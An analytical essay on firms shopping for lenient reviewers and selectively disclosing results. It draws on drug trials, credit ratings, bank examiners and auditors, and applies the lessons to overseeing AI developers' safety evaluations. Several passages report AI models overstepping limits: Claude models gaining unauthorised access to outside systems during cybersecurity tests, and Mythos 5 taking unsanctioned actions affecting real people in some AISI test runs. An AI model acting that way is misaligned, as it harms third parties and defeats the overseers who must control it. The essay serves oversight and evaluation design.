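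### Drug trials that regulators saw and doctors didn't

Research on antidepressants shows whether good and bad results had different chances of appearing in medical journals, a comparison that is missing for pesticides. Journal readers had only part of the full file held by the FDA. A company seeking approval for a drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, which receives the plans before the trials begin.

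In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. They found 74 trials with 12,564 patients. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* recounts that the FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and that journals had published all but one of those. Results from 23 of the 74 trials had not been published. Journal articles had made some of the other unsuccessful trials look successful. Only 11% of the trials that the FDA did not consider positive had been published in a form that matched the FDA's view.

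Antidepressants looked about a third more effective in the published trials than in the full set of trials in the FDA's files. Their average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. All 12 drugs looked weaker in the FDA's data, by between 10% for fluoxetine and 41% for nefazodone, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

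Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, which the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013:

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials reported accurately | Nearly all | 100% |
| Other trials reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
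| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average effect in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The FDA and journal readers saw very different evidence on vilazodone, one of the newer drugs. The FDA had seven trials, of which two were positive, and journals published only those two. If each trial had been like the 70% test in the earlier examples, the two published trials would have raised a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.84, while all seven would have lowered it to 0.07.

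About half the trials of FDA-approved antidepressants were not positive, so a failed trial is fairly weak evidence that a drug doesn't work. The FDA knew about all seven vilazodone trials when it approved the drug in 2011, but a doctor who relied on the journals could not have made the same judgement.

Publishing a trial doesn't guarantee that readers learn its result. Two trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, each failed on the main measure agreed with the FDA. One article pooled their data, used a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out, and reported the resulting positive finding in its abstract. It reported the individual trials' failures on the fifth page of its results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the FDA's figures, the combined result was not statistically significant.

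These numbers are better evidence of selection than the pesticide figures, because the chance of accurate publication depended heavily on the result. But they don't show who did the selecting, because a company may decide not to submit a failed trial, or a journal may reject it because the result seems uninteresting.

For the newer drugs, the gap between journals and FDA files was 0.05, down from 0.10, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no selective reporting for the two most recent drugs, both from 2013. They credit much of the improvement to rules on registering trials and reporting results, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have substantially improved reporting without those rules.

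## Evidence that firms choose the reviewer

A firm that expects a bad verdict may take all its evidence to a different reviewer instead of withholding some of it. Choosing, or switching to, the reviewer the firm expects to be most favourable is called forum shopping. This is harder to measure than a missing study, because firms also change reviewers for innocent reasons such as cost, and nobody sees the verdict the old reviewer would have given. Economists have found ways around these problems in credit ratings, bank supervision and auditing.

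### Credit ratings

Companies and banks that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate the risk of default. In 2009, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model in which ratings become inflated even though every agency is honest, because the issuer collects several ratings and publishes the best.

Suppose two agencies independently rate a bond, and each is equally likely to rate it one notch too high or one notch too low, so each is right on average. If the issuer publishes the better rating, it is too low only when both agencies err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time. The published rating is therefore half a notch too high on average. With three agencies to choose from, it is three-quarters of a notch too high. If the bond is so complex that the agencies miss by two notches, the inflation doubles. The inflation therefore grows when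 there are more honest reviewers to choose from or when the product is harder to judge.

If issuers shop like this, a bond with only one top rating probably failed to get a second, so bonds with two should perform better. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, 2013) tested this on 2,790 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) from 1997 to 2007. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and divides the income into slices, the safest of which usually get the top rating, AAA.

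Investors seem to have expected issuers to shop for ratings. They demanded about 0.05 percentage points more yield on AAA slices when only one of the two big agencies had rated the CDO. Even on a more cautious estimate of 0.04 points, a second rating was worth about $1.5 million on a typical deal, roughly three times the usual fee.

But the CDOs with a single rating did better. After adjusting for year of issue and type of collateral, their odds of an "event of default", a breach of conditions in the prospectus, were 0.28 times the odds for CDOs with both ratings. The ratio was 0.37 when Griffin and colleagues also adjusted for how risky investors had thought each deal was. Only about 11% of the deals had a single rating, so the comparison depends on a fairly small and possibly unusual group.

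Griffin and colleagues think the agencies were catering, or bending their own standards to keep customers. They obtained both agencies' model assumptions for 716 CDOs. The agencies' default probabilities differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would be linked differed by 57%. Yet in the larger sample, among slices that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% by value.

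The agencies narrowed the gap between their models by adjusting the results. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P approved a slice about 7% larger than its own model allowed. In the opposite case, Moody's exceeded its model by 3.5%. Larger adjustments predicted larger downgrades later, which counts against the explanation that analysts had good reasons the models missed.

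S&P and Moody's didn't discuss their results with each other, but the banker arranging a deal could tell one agency what the other was thinking. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he was able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

Counting switches is a misleading way to measure shopping when reviewers cater to their customers. A reviewer that gives in to the threat of losing a customer keeps that customer, so the records show no switch.

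Benmelech and Dlugosz had reached a different conclusion in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009). They found that agencies were more likely to downgrade slices with a single rating, as the shopping theory predicts, although more than 80% of slices had two or three ratings. Griffin and colleagues reply that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities inside CDOs, not the CDOs themselves, and used data that ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues' own result held when they looked only at CDOs with the same kind of collateral.

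The evidence of shopping in the strict sense is better for ordinary corporate bonds. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how generously each agency rated each firm compared with other agencies. New bonds were more likely to have ratings from the agencies that favoured the firm, especially when the bond had only one rating. Issuers also sequenced their ratings, often delaying a less favourable one until after they had sold the bond.

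Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default. But buyers allowed for the bias by demanding higher yields. They could do this because published ratings showed how generously an agency had rated a firm in the past. An AI overseer would find it much harder to correct for bias, because evaluators publish few verdicts on each developer.

The evidence on bonds is not unanimous. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, which found no support for shopping, although it did find that competition from a third agency, Fitch, had inflated the other two agencies' ratings. In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) consider two reasons other than shopping that an issuer might buy an extra rating. It may give investors new information, or it may help the bond qualify under regulations that refer to ratings.

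### Bank examiners

American banks can choose their regulators to some extent. A bank with a national charter answers to a federal regulator, while one with a state charter answers to its state and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. If riskier banks choose softer regulators, a simple comparison of the regulators' verdicts can't show whether differences come from the regulators' strictness or the banks' condition.

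*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses a rota to separate the examiner's effect on scores from the bank's. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The bank doesn't choose who comes next, and its financial condition doesn't affect the order. So if one type of examiner consistently gives worse scores, the cause is probably the examiner rather than the bank.

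Examiners score each bank from 1 to 5, where 1 is best. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. For downgrades to a score of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, so the average score got worse after federal visits and partly recovered after state ones. When the examiner changed from state to federal, a bank's score worsened by about a third of a standard deviation, measured against the bank's own scores over time. The gap between federal and state scores was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

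The true gap may be even larger, because some banks appear to have improved their accounts shortly before a federal examiner was due.

States with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure. A bank was also more likely to fail later if its state examiners had been much more lenient with it than its federal ones. This suggests that state examiners were slow to act on real problems, though it doesn't prove that their leniency caused the failures. Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of the leniency than anything else they tested, and that shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. They found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

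Before the rotation began, banks faced both strict and lenient examiners in every period. Supervision became more lenient once the examiners took turns, so alternating a strict overseer with a lenient one is worse than having the strict one examine every time.

The rota is a good test of leniency because banks can't choose their examiner under it. For the same reason, it shows what a bank could gain by choosing its regulator, but not whether banks try to. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Rosen and Rezende suggesting that banks do seek softer regulators by changing charter, merging or moving.

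The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 because its existing regulators were looking harder at its property appraisals and had criticised one of its riskier types of mortgage. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

Countrywide may not be typical. Banks in Agarwal and colleagues' sample rarely switched charter, and their switches were unrelated to whether a state or federal examiner was in charge at the time. Many banks choose a charter for ordinary reasons. Small banks tend to prefer state charters because the fees are lower, and large banks that want branches in several states tend to prefer national charters.

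### Auditors

An auditor may warn investors that a company's accounts are unreliable or that the company might not survive. Managers who expect such a warning may replace the auditor with one less likely to give it, a practice known as opinion shopping.

Early American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. The new opinions were generally no more favorable, so the researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

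Comparing companies' audit opinions before and after they switch auditors can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 companies had clean opinions last year but are now in trouble. Their present auditors would each give a warning with probability 0.9, and new ones would do so with probability 0.6. If all 100 companies switch, about 60 get a warning, compared with none the year before. Opinions appear to get worse after the switch, even though switching spared about 30 companies a warning.

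Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, avoided this mistake by including British companies that had kept their auditors. Lennox used data on both groups to model the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice. Companies were more likely to switch if the model predicted a more favourable opinion from a new auditor.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the same method to American companies between 1996 and 1998. The sample had 18,445 cases where a company kept its auditor and 828 where it dismissed one. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping led to 17% of the dismissals, or about 140. That is less than 1% of all cases, because companies seldom dismiss an auditor.

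The model infers motives from predicted opinions, so the 17% could be wrong, but other evidence supports the inference. Compared with other dismissals, these came later in the reporting period, when a company has a clearer idea of what its auditor will say. Audit committees, which oversee the audit for shareholders, were also more likely to disapprove of them. When a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave.

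A new auditor may give a more favourable opinion because it knows less about the company. In *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, Lennox found that British companies switched auditors to avoid unfavourable reports between 1987 and 1994, and that new auditors' reports were less accurate because the auditors were less well informed. An AI evaluator that has never tested a developer's earlier models could make the same mistake, even if its standards are high.

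Later research found opinion shopping in other periods and countries. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes a study of more than 11,000 distressed American companies between 2004 and 2012, which linked the practice to worse audits. The American Accounting Association, which published the study, says that most of the companies had shopped for opinions. This makes the practice sound far more common than Lennox's estimate does, but the study covered only distressed companies and seems to have counted keeping a lenient auditor as well as switching to one.

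A company can also shop for an opinion within an audit firm by getting a different partner to sign it. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies shopped successfully by changing firm but not by changing partner, whereas an earlier study had found shopping between partners in China. A disclosure log that names only the evaluating organisation would not show a change of evaluator within it, so it may be worth recording who led the evaluation.

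### Medical devices and ethics boards

The evidence on medical devices is mostly anecdotal. In the EU, organisations called notified bodies certify the riskier devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and a certificate from any notified body is valid across the EU. In 2012, undercover reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an imaginary hip implant, based on a model withdrawn over safety problems, and found a notified body willing to approve it.

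The investigation suggests that a manufacturer with a bad product could have found a lenient reviewer. It doesn't show how often real manufacturers left a strict reviewer, and there seems to be no count of such moves comparable to the audit studies. EU law now requires manufacturers to tell a new notified body about earlier refusals and withdrawn applications.

American ethics boards are the main case in which officials looked into shopping for a reviewer and decided it was not a problem. These boards, formally called institutional review boards, must approve many kinds of medical research on people before it starts. In 1998, government inspectors reported hearing of "a few situations" in which researchers or companies had been unhappy with one board and switched to another without telling it. The inspectors had no objection to second opinions, but they recommended a duty to disclose earlier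 reviews so that the second board would know about the first one's concerns.

The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) asked for public comments on the idea. It noted that the inspectors had not estimated how common the practice was, and asked for figures and specific examples. It also warned that the agency might struggle to detect violations if it did not know about the earlier review.

FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) reports that the agency received 55 comments. Most commenters said they had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping for a review board and did not consider it a significant problem. Many also worried that sharing information between boards would add work and cause delays. The federal office that protects people in research had no reason to believe that the practice happened regularly in studies funded by its department. The FDA dropped the proposed rule,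 concluding that shopping "either does not occur or does not present a problem" serious enough to need one.

The comments couldn't show whether shopping for a board was rare or just hidden, because few people are in a position to see it. The second board doesn't know that the researcher applied to another board first. The first board may notice that an application has disappeared, but not where it went. The researcher knows about both applications but has little reason to tell a regulator.

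The comments are only weak evidence that shopping is rare. Suppose the probability that most commenters report no first-hand knowledge is 0.95 if shopping is rare, and 0.8 if it is common but hidden. Someone who started with even odds should then raise the probability that shopping is rare only to 0.54. The numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar result, since people who can't see a practice will usually report that they haven't seen it.

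There are better reasons to think that shopping was uncommon. Many boards belong to a hospital or university, whose researchers usually can't take a study elsewhere. The inspectors expected a disclosure duty to matter most for companies and researchers that used independent boards. Shopping may therefore have been rare overall but more common among those that could choose freely. Nobody appears to have checked by comparing the boards' files, as Mie and Rudén did with pesticide dossiers. The FDA may have been right that a rule wasn't worth its cost, but it didn't have evidence that shopping does not occur.

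### Who pays, what stays hidden and how far reviewers differ

| Setting | Who pays the reviewer | Can the firm hide a bad verdict? | Do reviewers differ? | Evidence of shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDOs before the financial crisis | Issuer | Yes, for a small fee | Yes, in their assumptions | Some, but catering fits the data better |
| Corporate bonds | Issuer | It can delay one until after the sale | Yes, in their generosity to each firm | Good |
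| US state-chartered banks | Partly the bank, through fees | Not easily, as state and federal examiners share results | Yes, federal examiners are stricter | Some, from charter switches |
| US company audits | Company | Partly, though it must report dismissals and disagreements | Yes | Good, for about 17% of dismissals |
| EU medical devices | Manufacturer | Less easily than before | Probably | Anecdotal |
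| US ethics boards | Institution or sponsor | Yes, at the time of the FDA's inquiry | Unknown | A few reports |

Reviewers differ in every setting where researchers have measured firms' shopping for reviewers, since a firm gains nothing by switching to one that would say the same thing. Equally strict reviewers can still differ because they make different mistakes, as the agencies do in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. AI developers could therefore shop among equally strict evaluators, because testing a complex model gives uncertain results.

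A firm can shop for a reviewer without hiding an earlier refusal. Lennox found opinion shopping in the United States even though companies there must promptly report that they have dismissed an auditor and whether they had disagreed with it. Countrywide could hardly have concealed its change of regulator. Secrecy mainly affects whether others can take the shopping into account, as the buyers of corporate bonds did.

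A reviewer paid by the firm it reviews may soften its verdict to keep the customer. Rating agencies are the clearest example. Reviewers can also go easy on a firm because they care about the local economy. State bank examiners, for example, were most lenient when local unemployment was high.

Private AI evaluators under contract can face all three conditions, since the developer may pay them, bind them to confidentiality and choose among several with different methods. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute don't depend on developers for income, but they do need developers to give them access to unreleased models. A developer could threaten to withhold that access, much as a banker could threaten to drop a rating agency. No public evidence shows that an institute has softened a verdict for this reason. If one did, the disclosure log would record only a clearance, with no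 change of reviewer.

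## Checking for missing results and a suspicious order

A disclosure log contains only what its compiler has found out. Before trusting a series of clearances, an overseer should look for results missing from the log, check whether the order looks deliberate, and work out how much each verdict relied on earlier ones.

### What silence means

An overseer that knows a result exists should assume it is bad if the developer withholds it, because any developer whose result isn't the worst possible gains by showing it. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, set out the argument. Suppose the overseer knows that every developer has run a safety test whose score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Only a developer that scored 0 gains nothing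 by disclosing its score, so the overseer should read a missing score as 0.

Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that the argument fails if a firm might have nothing to disclose. Suppose 25 out of 100 developers never ran the test, and the overseer can't tell which. Developers that did run it stay silent if they scored below 33. These 25 developers average about 17, and the 25 untested models would have averaged 50. The silent group therefore averages 33, so a developer with a lower score does better by saying nothing.

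Overseers then treat a developer that hides a score of 5 as if it had scored 33. They also assign 33, instead of 50, to an honest developer that never ran the test. They would assign a silent developer 41 if half of all developers had skipped the test, and 17 if only four in 100 had.

AI overseers are usually in Dye's position, because developers run many tests in-house and there is no common list of required tests. But an overseer can restore the unravelling by asking whether a developer ran a particular test. A developer that admits running it but refuses to show the score reveals that the score is bad, and falsely denying that it ran the test is riskier than keeping quiet, because it is a lie. METR did something like this before OpenAI released GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the capabilities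 it had measured were not misleading.

Overseers need to ask specifically which tests the developer ran, on which versions of the model, how many times, and whether it stopped any run early. A developer asked only for "relevant" results can decide for itself what is relevant, as the pesticide companies did.

A developer can disclose results honestly and still leave some out. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August because it was assembling files requested by METR, an outside body. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other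 incidents as serious. An overseer that relied on the July announcement would have had an incomplete count, although nothing suggests that anyone had hidden the fourth incident.

A developer's own check for omissions is a weaker safeguard. For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or over-redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with a warning that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models.

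### Correcting for the number of tests

Suppose a safe model passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. An overseer with an even prior sees one pass. If that was the only run, the posterior probability that the model is safe is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

As with the 70% test earlier, the pass is worth less if the developer picked it from several runs. The table gives the figures for this test:

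| Runs, with one pass shown | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least once | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

The overseer sees the same reported pass in every row. It can't tell whether the pass is decent evidence or almost none unless it knows how many tests the developer ran. If it thinks one test and five tests are equally likely, its estimate should be about 0.63.

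An overseer learns much more from seeing all five results than from knowing only that there were five. Each pass multiplies the odds by 3, and each fail divides them by 7. The posterior is 0.996 after five passes, 0.92 after four passes and one fail, 0.36 after three passes and two fails, and about 0.001 after one pass and four fails.

These figures apply to independent runs. If the model gives nearly the same answers every time, five runs are little better than one, and a selected pass is worth close to 0.75. The overseer should ask what changed between runs, because new prompts or new testers make the runs more independent and picking the best one more misleading.

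The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 shows how much the full count of runs can matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Someone who saw five of the 43 runs, picked at random, would have had a 29% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and anyone who wanted to make the model look safe could have chosen from the 34 clean runs.

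### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the best-documented case of choosing among AI test results. Over three months, Meta tested 27 private variants on a chatbot leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Its total was 43 including the same site's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants in the same period, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

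They also tried the method themselves. Some of them work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or labs ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error around the first two scores overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits such noise when it submits several variants and keeps the one that scored highest. If Arena's margins are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

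The paper's own estimates of the gain are larger but inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objects that these numbers come from a simulation that uses an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Some of the simulated gain would also be real, since a company that tests variants of differing quality will tend to release a better one. The number of private tests is therefore much better established than their effect on the rankings.

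Arena also disputes that the practice was secret or favoured big companies. It says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows. Its first response, which Willison quotes on his blog, was that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. But a company can see the scores before deciding which model to release.

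A stronger defence is that Arena keeps collecting votes after the release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena planned to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A one-off safety evaluation has no such correction, but an overseer can add one by retesting the version the developer chose. With the pass rates above and one pass picked from five runs, a pass on the new test would raise the estimate from 0.55 to 0.78, and a fail would lower it to 0.15.

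### Asking what the public version leaves out

An overseer that has only a developer's published report can learn from a reviewer that has read the private one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing aims the company did not intend. The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

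Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. It had legitimate reasons for leaving some material out of the public version. It wanted to keep some weaknesses in its monitoring out of search indexes and AI training data, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Even so, an overseer that read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring.

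A second part of the same risk report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that research had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was consistent with this, at just below two, but it added that it seemed "plausible" that the true figure was higher, a doubt it left out of the public version. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

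Those doubts affected METR's conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

When a reviewer has seen the private version, the overseer should ask whether the hidden material mattered to the reviewer's conclusion, and in which direction. METR has negotiated the right to answer the first part in public. Its *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. An overseer can check most of that report's reasoning for itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,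 so readers have to take much more of it on trust. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The overseer should also keep every version it receives. When Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed both versions and published a list of the differences between its two reviews. Without such a list, a later overseer might not realise that a favourable opinion refers to an earlier version.

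### Testing the order

If each clearance is worth something to a developer by itself, the developer usually does best to approach the body closest to approving first and the strictest last. An overseer can test for this order if it ranks the bodies before looking at the dates, because someone who already knows the order can too easily find reasons why the first body was the most lenient. The ranking should reflect how much persuading each body needed for this kind of model, so past verdicts are a better guide than published thresholds alone.

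Four overseers can receive a model in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If a developer chose the order at random, it would run from easiest to strictest about 4% of the time. Over 20 releases, the chance of at least one such match is 57%, so a single match in that many releases is weak evidence that the developer chose the order deliberately.

A pattern is harder to explain as chance when a developer keeps producing it. By chance alone, two releases would both match once in 576 pairs, and at least two of five releases would match 1.6% of the time.

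Even when a developer doesn't plan the order, a lenient body may come first because it asks for less paperwork and is ready sooner. Suppose one developer in ten always chooses an easiest-first order on purpose, and the rest end up with that order a quarter of the time. Seeing a developer use that order once raises the probability that it was deliberate from 0.1 to only 0.31, but seeing it three times raises the probability to 0.88.

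The three matches are this strong as evidence only if the developer chose the order separately each time. If a standing agreement always gives one institute access a month before the others, three releases under that agreement provide no more evidence than one. The overseer should count decisions about the order, which may be fewer than the releases.

The overseer must also decide in advance what counts as a match. Four of the 24 possible orders are either exactly easiest-first or one swap of neighbours away from it, so a test that allows one swap will produce a match by chance one time in six. A developer trying to start a persuasion cascade would not begin with the friendliest body, because the others would learn nothing from its approval. If the overseer tests for the order such a developer would use as well as the exact easiest-first order, its chance of a false alarm is one in 12, twice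 what it would be for easiest-first alone.

The test uses the dates on which each body received the evidence. Outsiders can't run it on Claude Mythos 5.1, because the public record doesn't give that date for any of the bodies in its log. Where the test is possible, a match is enough to justify asking for the emails and meeting records that would show who chose the order and why, but not enough to accuse anyone.

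### Innocent reasons for the order

A developer asked about a suspicious order will probably have an explanation, and it may well be true. Where possible, the overseer should check it with someone other than the developer.

| Explanation | Who can confirm it | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some bodies lacked security clearance | The agency that grants clearances | Each body got the sensitive results soon after its staff were cleared | The developer also held back results that needed no clearance |
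| A body had no capacity | That body | It has a record of declining or postponing the test | It had staff available and never received an offer |
| A government set the order | That government | A dated request, sent before the developer acted and preferably to its competitors too | The developer kept the same order after the government withdrew the request |
| The developer was fixing faults between tests | Whoever can inspect the model's version history | The first body also received the corrected model | The model hardly changed, or the developer never told later bodies about the fault |

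An explanation's timing matters as much as its content. In the testing dispute of September 2026, for example, the White House's request can explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute only if the request came before the release. The date of the request isn't public.

Fixing faults is the hardest explanation to judge, because a responsible developer should fix them. If a model fails a test at one body and the developer repairs it before going to the next, the earlier failure is evidence about a different model. Counting it in full would penalize the developer for a fault it had repaired. But the developer may have trained the model to pass that particular test without making it much safer.

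*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests how large this effect can be. In one experiment, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training set from none to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little improvement on other tasks. Arena objected that the benchmark is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, and so can't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. Many safety tests are also fixed sets of questions, so this objection offers an overseer little reassurance. The body that found the fault should test the repaired model with questions the developer hasn't seen.

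### Discounting a verdict that relied on an earlier one

Suppose one body has cleared a model after its own test, with the same pass rates as before, so the estimate is 0.75. A second body then clears the model. If the second body ran an independent test and followed the result, its clearance multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the estimate to 0.9. If it would have cleared the model whatever it found, the estimate stays at 0.75.

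Usually the overseer won't know which of these happened, but it can estimate the probability of each. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the later body simply followed the earlier one. It would then clear a safe model with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Its clearance therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.95 / 0.65, or about 1.46.

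| Chance that the later body simply followed | Its clearance multiplies the odds by | Estimate after both clearances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 2.09 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

A refusal after an earlier clearance needs no such discount, because the body that refused can't have been following that clearance. The refusal divides the odds by 7 and lowers the estimate to 0.3, no matter how often that body follows others.

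The log can help the overseer choose the right row. A body that issued its verdict two days after receiving the evidence, or whose report mentions no tests of its own, probably relied on the earlier verdict. Asking that body what it would have decided on its own evidence alone is better than inferring this from the log, and getting the finding itself is better still. If the model failed that body's own test but the body cleared it out of respect for the earlier verdict, the overseer should enter a fail, which again gives 0.3.

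An overseer can also depend on the developer for its evidence, rather than on another overseer. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic and METR both concluded that the risk was low, largely from the same evidence. METR's agreement still has some value, because its reviewers could spot weak arguments and did criticise the monitoring. But they had no way of noticing if the internal report left out a test.

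METR had much deeper access for its November assessment of research speed. Between 12 August and 29 October, it saw internal training measurements and scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. But, as Brinsa notes, it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so any error in Anthropic's scores could have misled METR too.

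## Writing a disclosure-parity rule

An overseer that looks for missing results depends on the developer to answer its questions. A disclosure-parity rule would require the developer to give every overseer the same evidence at the same time, including any earlier refusals. No AI law includes such a rule yet, so drafters have to borrow from other fields.

Two American securities rules come closest to a disclosure-parity rule. Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, is meant to stop companies giving important news to favoured investors and analysts before everyone else. The SEC's Rule 17g-5 gives competing credit rating agencies access to the evidence that one agency receives. EU law requires medical device manufacturers to declare earlier refusals, and food and pesticide companies to report studies when they commission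 them. Clinical trial registries do something similar for medicine.

### Which evidence to cover

Regulation FD covers "material nonpublic information" (eCFR, *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, July 2026). American courts treat information as material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025), in *Managers’ Private Communications with Analysts*, call this definition "fairly vague", and the SEC had to issue guidance listing seven kinds of information that were more likely to count. If an AI rule also used the word "material", the developer would be the first to judge what qualified. The pesticide companies judged their own studies in this way, and regulators often disagreed with them.

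Rule 17g-5 gives the sender less discretion. It applies to structured finance products, such as the CDOs whose ratings proved unreliable in the financial crisis. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the hired rating agency to get the product's arranger to promise in writing that it will post "all information" it gives the agency for the rating, including anything it pays a third party to provide. An AI rule needs similar wording about third parties, because developers often hire contractors to run their tests.

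Neither securities rule covers evidence that the firm has shown to nobody. Under a rule modeled on either, a developer that ran a test five times and showed one overseer a single passing run would have to share only that run with the other overseers. The duty to disclose has to begin before the developer has any results if it is to cover the other four runs.

The EU's Regulation 2019/1381 does this for food and pesticides. Companies must tell EFSA about a study when they commission it, giving its title, scope, laboratory and dates. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA, so it can compare the two lists. In the United States, sponsors must register most later-stage drug trials soon after the first patient enrols, and must usually post the results within a year of collecting the main data.

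The best evidence that registration works comes from antidepressant trials. Journals reported on newer drugs more accurately, and Turner and colleagues attributed much of this improvement to registration and reporting rules. The EU's study register is much newer, and there is no such evidence for it yet.

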